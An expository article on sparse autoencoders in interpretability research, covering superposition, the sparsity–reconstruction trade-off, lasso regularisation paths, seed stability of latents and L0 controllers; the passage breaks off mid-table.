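# Regularisation paths and the trade-off between sparsity and generalisation in sparse autoencoders

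## What a sparse autoencoder trades against what

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the larger network produces while processing a token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE approximates this list as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned set, with most of the weights at zero. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, and hope that each direction will stand for one concept a person can recognise. Using fewer directions per input shortens the description of the activation and may make it easier to read, but it also makes the approximation less accurate.

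### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neurons, the individual entries of the activation, are the obvious units to interpret. Some respond to one clear thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and you can infer very little about the input from knowing that it fired.

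The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of others. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active, because they are then rarely active together.

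Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, by a pigeonhole argument that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, and Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Their network has a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's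 token correctly and assigns equal probability to the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

So superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one. SAEs don't strictly depend on it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remark in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if part of the network's computation worked some other way.

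### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, someone who sees only the activations has to work out both the directions and the amount of each. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. There are more unknown amounts than numbers in the activation, so the problem is solvable only because we know that most of the amounts are zero.

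An SAE attacks the problem with two layers of weights. For an activation x with n entries, the standard design is:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the centred activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f(x) has M entries, where M is normally much larger than n. Each entry is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds everything up to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns together form the dictionary, and M is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

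Early papers used "feature" both for the SAE's learned units and for the concepts inside the studied network. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the learned units latents and keeps "feature" for the concepts. This distinction is useful because whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question, and using the same name for both makes it look settled.

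Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over a great many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by the sparsity coefficient λ. At λ = 0 the SAE can use every latent on every input without penalty, while at a very large λ it minimises the loss by using none. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the data. If every activation in the data doubles, the squared error quadruples while the L1 term doubles, so the same λ produces less sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues rescale their data to a standard size before training, partly so that a coefficient chosen at one layer will transfer to another.

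The loss as written can be reduced without any gain in sparsity. Suppose a latent has activation 4 and a decoder direction of length 1. If its encoder weights and bias are divided by 100 and its decoder direction is multiplied by 100, its activation falls to 0.04 and its penalty to a hundredth of what it was. Its contribution to the reconstruction is still 4, and the same latents are active on the same inputs. Without a constraint, gradient descent would lower the penalty this way, by shrinking activations and growing the decoder. Bricken and colleagues, and most work since, therefore hold every decoder direction at length 1. In Gemma Scope's training runs, Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the directions after each update and also removed the part of the gradient that points along them.

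Fixing the lengths of the decoder vectors prevents an SAE from lowering its L1 penalty by scaling activations down and decoder vectors up, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The penalty still pushes each activation towards zero, so L1-trained SAEs systematically underestimate activations, an effect called shrinkage.

### L0 and L1

What researchers want to limit is the number of active latents. That number, averaged over inputs, is the L0. What the loss above penalises is the L1, the sum of the activations' sizes. With only five latents it is easy to see how far apart the two can be:

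| Latent activations | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2.5 |

Halving the first vector halves its L1 and doesn't change its L0. Every latent is active in the third vector, but its L1 is still lower than the first vector's.

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. The count stays the same while an activation falls from 3 to 0.001, then drops by one when the activation reaches zero, so its slope does not indicate which way to move. The L1 penalty has a constant slope for every positive activation, so it keeps pushing weak activations down until they reach zero. This makes L1 a workable substitute for L0, though some later training methods get around the problem in other ways. Researchers still report L0 when they evaluate a finished SAE. The figure is an average, so an L0 of 50 could mean 10 active latents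 on one token and 90 on the next.

### Measuring fit

The simplest measure of fit is the mean squared error (MSE), the first term of the loss averaged over a dataset. It depends on the scale of the activations, so it is unsuitable for comparing layers. Dividing by the variance of the data removes this dependence. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines the fraction of variance unexplained as Var(x − x̂) / Var(x). The variance explained is one minus this fraction, so it is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly.

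Papers do not all use the same formula. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of x, without subtracting the mean. If the activations share a large common component, an SAE that had learned only that component would look reasonably good by this formula but useless by one that subtracts the mean. Comparing percentages from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

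These measures also treat all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the language model is sensitive to them. To find out, researchers run the model, swap the activation for its reconstruction, let the computation continue, and record how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises (the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next). Lieberum and colleagues take this rise, the delta LM loss, as their primary measure. A common variant, loss recovered, puts the result on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros:

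1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. If, for example, the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.5 with the SAE in place (invented numbers), loss recovered is 95%, but the rise of 0.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about 39%.

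Real SAEs can also have similar variance explained but different delta LM loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that loss rose consistently more for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the outputs of attention or MLP layers, although the unexplained variance was roughly comparable. They conjecture that a small error in the residual stream can do a lot of harm because the stream is the running total through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, whereas one layer's output is a small share of that total.

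### Three senses of generalisation

An SAE that "generalises" may do any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can generalise in the ordinary machine-learning sense by reconstructing held-out activations from the same distribution as its training set. Most published fit numbers measure this. *Llama Scope*, for example, evaluates on 50 million held-out tokens sampled from the training distribution. This is also the least demanding sense of generalisation, because SAEs are often trained on hundreds of millions or billions of activations, and an SAE that sees each one only once has little opportunity to memorise any of them.

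Results are more mixed on whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps working when the distribution changes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs for a specific domain with Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones and reports variance explained about 15–20% higher for the specialised SAEs at every L0, which suggests that fit depends a good deal on how well the training text matches the test text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether latents that track answerability on one dataset still track it on others. The best latents reached an accuracy of around 0.8 on the original kind of data, against 0.9 for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations). On other datasets, performance varied widely, and only a few of the top latents did as well as the probe.

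The data distribution can change even when the concepts in it stay the same. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this case by changing how concepts are combined. The training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data pair 1 with 3. In a toy version, even SAEs with full supervision failed to reconstruct the new pairing. Sparse coding recovered all the concepts. It solves for the best sparse description of each input separately, whereas an SAE computes the description in one pass through an encoder. The toy case at least shows that an SAE can fail on new combinations of concepts it was trained on.

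Finally, another training run may find some of the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for the initial weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents on the small model Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were wider. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

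*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement between runs. Across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, a latent from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average. This figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the paper used a different model and SAE, and a more lenient matching rule that compares only decoder directions. The latents that came back in nearly every run accounted for most of the reconstruction, while those that almost never did were rarer and mattered little individually. As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run, which suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds had divided the same information into different latents.

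SAEs can reconstruct activations well without learning repeatable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly. It compares SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, the share of strictly matched latents was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Even two full training runs can have little in common, so the 29% is less poor than it looks, but the 2% is hard to explain in this way.

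### Why interpretability needs its own measurements

Sparsity and fit are directly measurable, by counting the active latents and computing the reconstruction error, but neither is the same as interpretability. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a thought experiment in which an SAE has infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing.

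A better fit at a given sparsity also doesn't guarantee more correct latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic data with known features and allowed fewer active latents than were needed to represent the data. Under that limit, an SAE whose latents blended several features had a lower MSE (2.73) than one the researchers constructed from the true features (4.88).

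Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers use proxies. In a common one, a second language model describes a latent from examples of text that activate it, and researchers then test whether the description predicts where else the latent will activate. These scores are informative up to a point, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they can fail to tell a trained network from one with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning. They found nothing satisfactory and relied on several signals, including reading through the latents by hand.

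## The L1 regularisation path, in regression and in autoencoders

Tibshirani proposed the lasso, linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, in 1996, long before anyone trained an SAE. An algorithm can compute the lasso's solutions exactly for every value of λ, and statisticians have proved many results about which of those solutions contain the right variables. Training an SAE with the same penalty is a harder optimisation problem, and only part of the lasso theory applies to it.

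### The lasso path

Linear regression predicts a response from several predictors, for example the price of a house from its floor area and its age. With n observations, the responses form a vector y with n entries, and each of the p predictors forms a column x_j of a matrix X. The prediction is Xw, where w holds one coefficient per predictor. The lasso chooses w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The regularisation path is the set of minimising w's as λ runs through all its values.

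At a minimum, no small change to any coefficient lowers the loss. Write r = y − Xw for the residual, the part of the response that the model has not explained. Increasing w_j reduces the squared error at a rate of 2x_jᵀr, and moving a coefficient away from zero costs λ per unit. This gives the optimality conditions:

2x_jᵀr = λ sign(w_j) if w_j ≠ 0

|2x_jᵀr| ≤ λ if w_j = 0

For a nonzero coefficient the gain in fit and the penalty balance exactly. For a zero coefficient the gain from moving it is no larger than the penalty. If all the columns have the same length, x_jᵀr measures how strongly a predictor correlates with the residual, so the predictors in the model all correlate with it equally strongly, and no predictor outside the model does so more strongly. (Many papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which makes their λ half of the one used here.)

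The lasso is simplest when the columns of X are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each coefficient can then be found separately. The lasso takes the ordinary least-squares coefficient c_j and moves it towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. For example, if the least-squares coefficients are 3, 1 and 0.4 and λ = 1, the lasso coefficients are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

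| λ | Coefficients | L0 | L1 | Squared error added by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0.4) | 3 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (2.6, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 3.2 | 0.48 |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10.16 |

Each coefficient shrinks linearly until it reaches zero, and the path bends at λ = 0.8, 2 and 6. In the table, at λ = 1, dropping the third variable adds only 0.16 to the error, while shrinking the other two adds 0.5. A model that kept the same two variables without shrinking their coefficients would be just as sparse and would fit better.

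When the predictors overlap, the coefficients affect each other, but the path still consists of straight pieces. Let J be the set of predictors with nonzero coefficients, and s the list of their signs. Solving the first optimality condition for the coefficients in J gives

w_J = (X_JᵀX_J)⁻¹ (X_Jᵀy − (λ/2) s)

On the right-hand side, λ appears only as the multiplier of a vector that is fixed while J and s stay the same. Over that range w_J changes linearly with λ, so the path can bend only where a coefficient leaves or reaches zero. The formula requires the predictors in J to be linearly independent, since otherwise more than one w could attain the minimum. Gebken, Bieker and Peitz (2021), in *On the Structure of Regularization Paths for Piecewise Differentiable Regularization Terms*, recount a more general result that the path is piecewise linear whenever the loss is piecewise quadratic and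 the penalty is piecewise linear.

### Following the path from kink to kink

Because the path is made of straight pieces, an algorithm can find all of it by computing the kinks and joining them up. Markowitz used the idea for choosing investment portfolios in 1952, and others later applied it to the lasso under the name of homotopy methods. The version in Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, runs as follows, with λ rescaled to match the loss above:

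1. Start at the λ equal to twice the largest |x_jᵀy|. All coefficients are zero here, and the predictor that attains the maximum is the first to enter.
2. Use the formula for w_J to find the direction in which the coefficients move as λ falls.
3. Lower λ until one of two things happens. Either a predictor outside the model comes to correlate with the residual as strongly as those inside, and enters, or a coefficient inside the model reaches zero, and its predictor leaves.
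4. Record the kink, compute the new direction, and continue until λ reaches zero.

In the orthonormal example, the algorithm adds the first predictor at λ = 6, the second at 2 and the third at 0.8. No predictor leaves the model, but when predictors are correlated, the same one can enter and leave several times.

Least-angle regression, or LARS, arrives at nearly the same procedure from geometry. Efron, Hastie and colleagues introduced it in *Least Angle Regression* (2004). It begins with the predictor most correlated with the response. An older method, forward selection, would give that predictor its full least-squares coefficient. LARS, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, increases the coefficient gradually, which lowers the predictor's correlation with the residual until a second predictor is equally correlated with it. It then moves both coefficients in a direction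 that makes equal angles with the two predictors until a third is equally correlated, and so on until it reaches the full least-squares solution. The path differs from the lasso's only after a coefficient returns to zero, where LARS lets it change sign and the lasso stops it. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) notes that a single modification to LARS produces the exact lasso solutions.

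The time needed to compute the whole path depends on its number of linear segments. Each coefficient is negative, zero or positive, so p predictors allow 3^p sign patterns. Each pattern occurs on at most one segment, and Mairal and Yu show that a nonzero pattern and its exact opposite never both occur. The path therefore has at most (3^p + 1)/2 segments, or 29,525 for ten predictors.

Mairal and Yu also construct problems that reach this bound. Starting from a problem with k segments, they add a predictor whose column is very short and points almost along the response y, so it enters only when the other predictors already fit y almost perfectly. As its coefficient grows, its contribution approaches 2y, so the others must contribute −y. Their coefficients retrace their path to zero, then follow it again with opposite signs. The new path has 3k − 1 segments, so each added predictor roughly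 triples the number.

On real data, however, experience suggests that the number of segments grows only about linearly with the size of the problem. In *The Well Tempered Lasso*, Li and Singer (2018) attribute this to the bad cases depending on exact algebraic coincidences, which a little noise destroys. They add small Gaussian noise to every entry of an arbitrary X and prove that the number of segments is then, with high probability, at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Mairal and Yu show that an approximate path with on the order of 1/√ε segments can stay within a relative error of ε of the optimum along its whole length.

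### Predicting well and selecting correctly

Even with the whole path computed, the user must still choose a value of λ. The usual method is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data for many values of λ and keeps the value with the lowest prediction error on the rest. Many users also treat the variables with nonzero coefficients at that value as the ones that matter, but in general no single λ lets the lasso both predict best and select the right variables.

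Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved this in a very easy setting, where they predict one variable from many others, only one of which is related to it and the rest of which are independent noise. They use the λ that gives the lowest expected error on new data, which can be found only if the true distribution is known. As the number of observations grows, and the number of variables with it, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set of variables tends to 1. The selected set typically contains many noise variables. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) shows that the λ chosen by cross-validation approaches this same value, so more data does not help in practice either.

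A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are one relevant predictor with a large coefficient and 99 irrelevant ones, all orthonormal, and each least-squares coefficient has random error with a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 6, the lasso shrinks every coefficient by 3, or to zero if it is smaller than that. This removes nearly all the noise, leaving an average of 0.27 irrelevant predictors with nonzero coefficients, but it also makes the relevant coefficient 3 too small. The expected squared error of the coefficients is about 10. The error is lowest near λ = 3.9, where it is about 6.1 and about five irrelevant predictors remain. Each adds little error because its coefficient has been shrunk almost to zero, and keeping them adds less error than shrinking the relevant coefficient further would. A method that dropped the irrelevant predictors without shrinking the relevant coefficient would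 have an error of 1.

The conflict arises because a single number, λ, controls both which variables are removed and how much the coefficients of the rest shrink. A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients does not shrink them, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that cross-validation with this penalty can select the right model under certain conditions. They also prove that the lasso can select the right model if λ is larger than the prediction-optimal value, assuming, among other things, that the relevant effects are not too weak and that the irrelevant predictors don't resemble the relevant ones too closely.

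A larger λ does not always exclude the false variables without also excluding true ones, though. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors. Of these, 200 had a true coefficient of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the predictors by their least-squares coefficients almost always puts the 200 relevant ones first. On the lasso path, the first false variable entered after an average of only about 32 true ones over 100 repetitions. By the time all 200 had entered, about 15% of the selected variables were false.

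They also proved that this is unavoidable when a fixed fraction of the predictors is relevant and the problem is large. For any given share of true variables found, there is a minimum share of false ones among those selected, anywhere on the path. This holds even if the data contain no noise and the true effects are arbitrarily strong. The cause is again shrinkage. Early on the path λ is large, so the coefficients in the model are much too small, and the residual still contains a good part of the effect of every strong variable. With many such variables, the remainders add up to something that behaves like noise, and some irrelevant predictors correlate with it by chance strongly enough to enter the model. Penalising the number of nonzero coefficients avoids the problem when the effects are strong, but the computation can take exponentially long.

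The effect disappears when very few predictors are relevant. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 1,000 predictors and very strong effects, Su and colleagues found that all the relevant variables entered first as long as there were few enough of them. False variables began to enter much earlier when k, the number of relevant predictors, was near n/(2 ln p). This threshold is approximate, and false variables can enter early even below it. With 250 observations, 1,000 predictors and 18 relevant ones, just below the threshold, about 13% of the selected variables were false on average by the time all the true ones had entered.

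### One activation and a fixed dictionary

An SAE contains a lasso problem for every input. Fix the decoder, take one activation x, and look for the best latent activations f for that x alone. The task is to minimise

‖x − b_dec − W_dec f‖² + λ‖f‖₁, with no entry of f below zero

The n entries of the activation correspond to the observations, the decoder directions d_j to the predictors, and the latent activations to the coefficients. Latent activations can't be negative, which changes the optimality conditions only slightly. 2d_jᵀr equals λ for every active latent and is at most λ for every inactive one, where r is now the reconstruction error. Each input has its own path, which a homotopy method can also follow exactly.

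The orthonormal example can therefore be read as an SAE with three decoder directions at right angles. If an activation contains them at strengths 3, 1 and 0.4, the optimal latent activations at λ = 1 are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Every active latent is 0.5 too low, so weak activations shrink by a larger proportion than strong ones.

The lasso's trouble with selecting the right variables also carries over to autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark for SAEs with 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. An average activation contains 34 of these features. Putting n = 768 and p = 16,384 into the rough guide n/(2 ln p) gives about 40. With 34 active features, someone who knew all the true directions and solved the lasso exactly for each input would therefore be close to the regime in which false variables enter early. The comparison is loose,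 because Su and colleagues assume independent predictors with equal effects, while the benchmark has correlated and hierarchical features of varying strength. Still, an L1 penalty would not be sure to recover the right features, even with an exact solver and a perfect dictionary.

Li and Singer's theorem assumes at least as many observations as predictors, but an SAE dictionary normally has far more directions (the predictors) than the activation has entries (the observations). The theorem therefore doesn't rule out very long paths for SAE codes, although there is no evidence that such paths are common.

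### Learning the dictionary at the same time

For a fixed dictionary, the problem is convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two codes is never higher than the average of their losses. Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, so the starting point doesn't affect the loss a solver reaches. Gebken and colleagues note that convexity also makes every solution satisfying the first-order conditions an optimal trade-off between the two terms.

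Training an SAE also means learning the dictionary, so the loss contains the product of two unknowns, W_dec and f, which makes it non-convex. To see this, take an SAE that reconstructs well and swap two of its latents, along with their encoder weights, biases and decoder directions. The reconstructions stay the same. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped SAEs gives both latents the same blended direction, and the averaged SAE generally reconstructs worse than either.

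Reordered copies of one solution are harmless by themselves, but gradient descent can also end in solutions that differ in more than order, which is a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between SAEs trained from different random seeds, as one would expect if this happens. At low L0, some of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which they interpreted as evidence that training had settled in poor local minima.

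A regularisation path still exists in principle for such a problem, as the set of best solutions for all λ, but it need not be connected. Two quite different dictionaries can have nearly the same loss, so a tiny change in λ can make the best solution jump from one to the other. If the Pareto front is non-convex, a penalty with a single coefficient can also be unable to reach parts of it. Gebken and colleagues' results suggest that paths remain piecewise smooth for quite general penalties, but they assume a smooth loss, which an SAE with ReLU in its encoder does not have. Smooth pieces would not help much in practice anyway, because an ordinary training run has no way of staying on one.

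### What the encoder cannot compute

An SAE computes each code in one pass through its encoder instead of solving a lasso problem for each input. This is much faster, but the codes are in general not the best ones for the dictionary. The difference is known as the amortisation gap, because training spreads the work of finding codes over all inputs by fitting a single encoder.

A dictionary with three directions in a plane is enough to produce such a gap. Let the directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, about (0.71, 0.71), and let each activation contain only one feature. The lasso identifies the correct feature in each case. At λ = 0.2, the activation (2, 0) gets a code of 1.9 on the first latent and zero on the others, (0, 2) gets 1.9 on the second, and (0.71, 0.71) gets 0.9 on the third.

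No setting of the encoder's weights does the same. Each SAE latent is active on one side of a straight line and inactive on the other. The third latent should be inactive at (2, 0), at (0, 2) and at (0, 0), where no feature is present. But if these three points are on the inactive side, so is the whole triangle between them, which contains (0.71, 0.71). So the third latent either misses its own feature when that feature is weak or fires when that feature is absent. The lasso solver avoids this because it chooses all the activations jointly, so once the first latent has accounted for (2, 0), little is left for the third to explain.

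Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) for the theoretical limits of such encoders. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, sparse autoencoders failed on new pairings of concepts where sparse coding succeeded, which is consistent with those limits.

A better encoder may not solve this problem. The most direct test in *SynthSAEBench* uses Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have no separate encoder weights. They find the decoder direction that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on what remains a fixed number of times, so the latents compete. On the benchmark, these SAEs explained more variance than any other type but were poor at recovering the true features, both when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the decoder directions with the true ones and when they tested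 each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, holding the L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more variance and the other SAEs less, but the Matching Pursuit latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the more flexible encoding lowers the error by using accidental overlaps between directions, and suggest that this may be why the simple encoder has been so hard to improve on.

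This is good evidence that closing the gap in reconstruction is not enough to find better features, but weaker evidence against better encoders. The dictionary was trained together with the encoding procedure, so the experiment does not show how Matching Pursuit would have done with a dictionary learned some other way. All the SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. This mismatch favours directions that blend features, and a more flexible encoding procedure may take that blending further. Matching Pursuit is also a greedy method for a fixed L0, so its results do not show what an exact lasso solver would do.

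### What a sweep over λ shows

Researchers who train SAEs at several values of λ usually train each one from scratch, so the sweep produces a set of separate solutions rather than a continuous path. Latent 500 in one run has no relation to latent 500 in the next, and if a concept has a latent at one λ but not at another, the cause may be the penalty or the random seed. Sweeps mostly report averages such as L0 and reconstruction error, which are more stable.

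In an early example from 2023, Cunningham and colleagues studied small Pythia models using SAEs that shared weights between encoder and decoder. They plotted the average number of active latents against the unexplained variance for an MLP layer and found a smooth curve, with no "knee" beyond which extra active latents suddenly stop helping. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

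The caution was justified, because one would also expect a smooth curve from data that do have a single correct decomposition. If every activation contained exactly ten features of equal strength, and the SAE found them without shrinkage, the error would fall in equal steps to zero at ten latents, forming a sharp knee. If each feature were instead half as strong as the one before, each further latent would remove only a quarter as much squared error as the last, and the curve would flatten gradually, even though the number of features is just as definite. Variation in the number of features per activation would smooth the curve further. So the missing knee mainly means that the right L0 cannot be read off the trade-off curve.

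More recent sweeps show the same general pattern. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions. As λ rose, L0 fell and squared error grew.

Held-out error is a less useful guide to choosing λ for an SAE than for a regression. With limited data, a regression's error on new observations first falls as λ decreases, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. Cross-validation therefore selects a λ in between, though it may be too small for selecting variables. An SAE usually has so much training data that its held-out reconstruction error can be expected to keep falling as λ falls, so choosing λ by that error alone would favour having no penalty.

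λ is also hard to interpret. In the orthonormal example, the L0 is the number of coefficients larger than λ/2, so it depends on how the coefficients are distributed. Raising λ from 0.8 to 2 removes one variable, and raising it from 2 to 6 removes the next. In an SAE, the dictionary also changes with λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the relation between λ and L0 as nonlinear and dependent on the model, which makes it difficult to compare two kinds of SAE at the same sparsity. A researcher who guesses a λ for each and trains both may find that one has an L0 of 20 and the other an L0 of 45.

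Their solution is a controller that adjusts λ during training until the SAE has the L0 they want. They use it for SAEs with an L1 penalty and for JumpReLU SAEs, another type whose sparsity depends on a coefficient. The controller multiplies λ by a number m, which it updates after every batch:

- It keeps a running average of the L0, made up of 99% of the previous average and 1% of the L0 on the current batch.
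- If the average is above the target, it multiplies m by 1 + Δ, and if the average is below, by 1 − Δ.
- The step Δ is 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × relative error), where the relative error is the distance from the target divided by the target. The tanh function levels off at 1, so Δ never exceeds 0.0003.
- The factor g is normally 1. It drops to 0.01 while the average is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting.

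Suppose the target is 25 and the average is 30. The relative error is 0.2 and tanh(2) is about 0.96, so m grows by about 0.029% per batch. If the L0 did not change, m would double in roughly 2,400 batches. Once the L0 begins to fall, m grows at a hundredth of that rate. Training lasts about 195,000 batches. For L1 SAEs, λ rises steadily from zero during the first third and the controller starts only afterwards, but that still leaves ample time for corrections. The controller also keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

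This method let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at chosen L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each, and compare different types at equal sparsity. Using several seeds separates the effect of sparsity from random variation between runs, which a sweep with one run per λ cannot do. The researcher still has to choose the target L0, and the controller will steer towards it whether or not it is a good choice.

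A run of this kind also passes through many values of λ before the final one. In a lasso with a unique solution, the final λ alone determines the result, but in an SAE the earlier values can influence which local minimum the training ends in. Two SAE runs that finish with the same λ and L0 may therefore have learned different dictionaries.

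## Whether sweeping one coefficient misses better sparse solutions

Each run in a sweep minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty multiplied by a coefficient λ. A solution might not minimise this sum at any λ, even if every solution with lower error is less sparse. A sweep would then miss it even with a perfect optimiser. An L1 penalty adds a separate problem because it measures the sizes of the activations rather than how many are nonzero.

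### What a weighted sum can reach

Among all possible SAEs of a given width, one dominates another if neither its L0 nor its error is higher and at least one of them is lower. The Pareto front consists of the SAEs that no other SAE dominates. A researcher who cares only about L0 and error has no reason to choose an SAE off the front, though two researchers may reasonably choose different points on it.

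Plot each SAE as a point, with its L0 on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical. A penalty on L0 itself selects the point with the smallest value of error + λ·L0. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their weighted averages, or the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. For any λ above zero, the selected point lies both on the Pareto front and on the edge of the hull. The proof is short:

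1. If another SAE dominated the selected one, its weighted sum would be smaller, which contradicts the selection.
2. Let m be the smallest weighted sum of any SAE. The weighted sum of an average of several points is the average of their weighted sums, so it is at least m. The whole hull therefore lies on or above the straight line error + λ·L0 = m. The selected point is on this line, so it cannot be in the interior of the hull.

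An SAE that is on the front but in the interior of the hull is therefore out of reach at every λ. Three SAEs are enough for an example:

| SAE | L0 | Error | Sum at λ = 0.2 | Sum at λ = 0.3 | Sum at λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13.5 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

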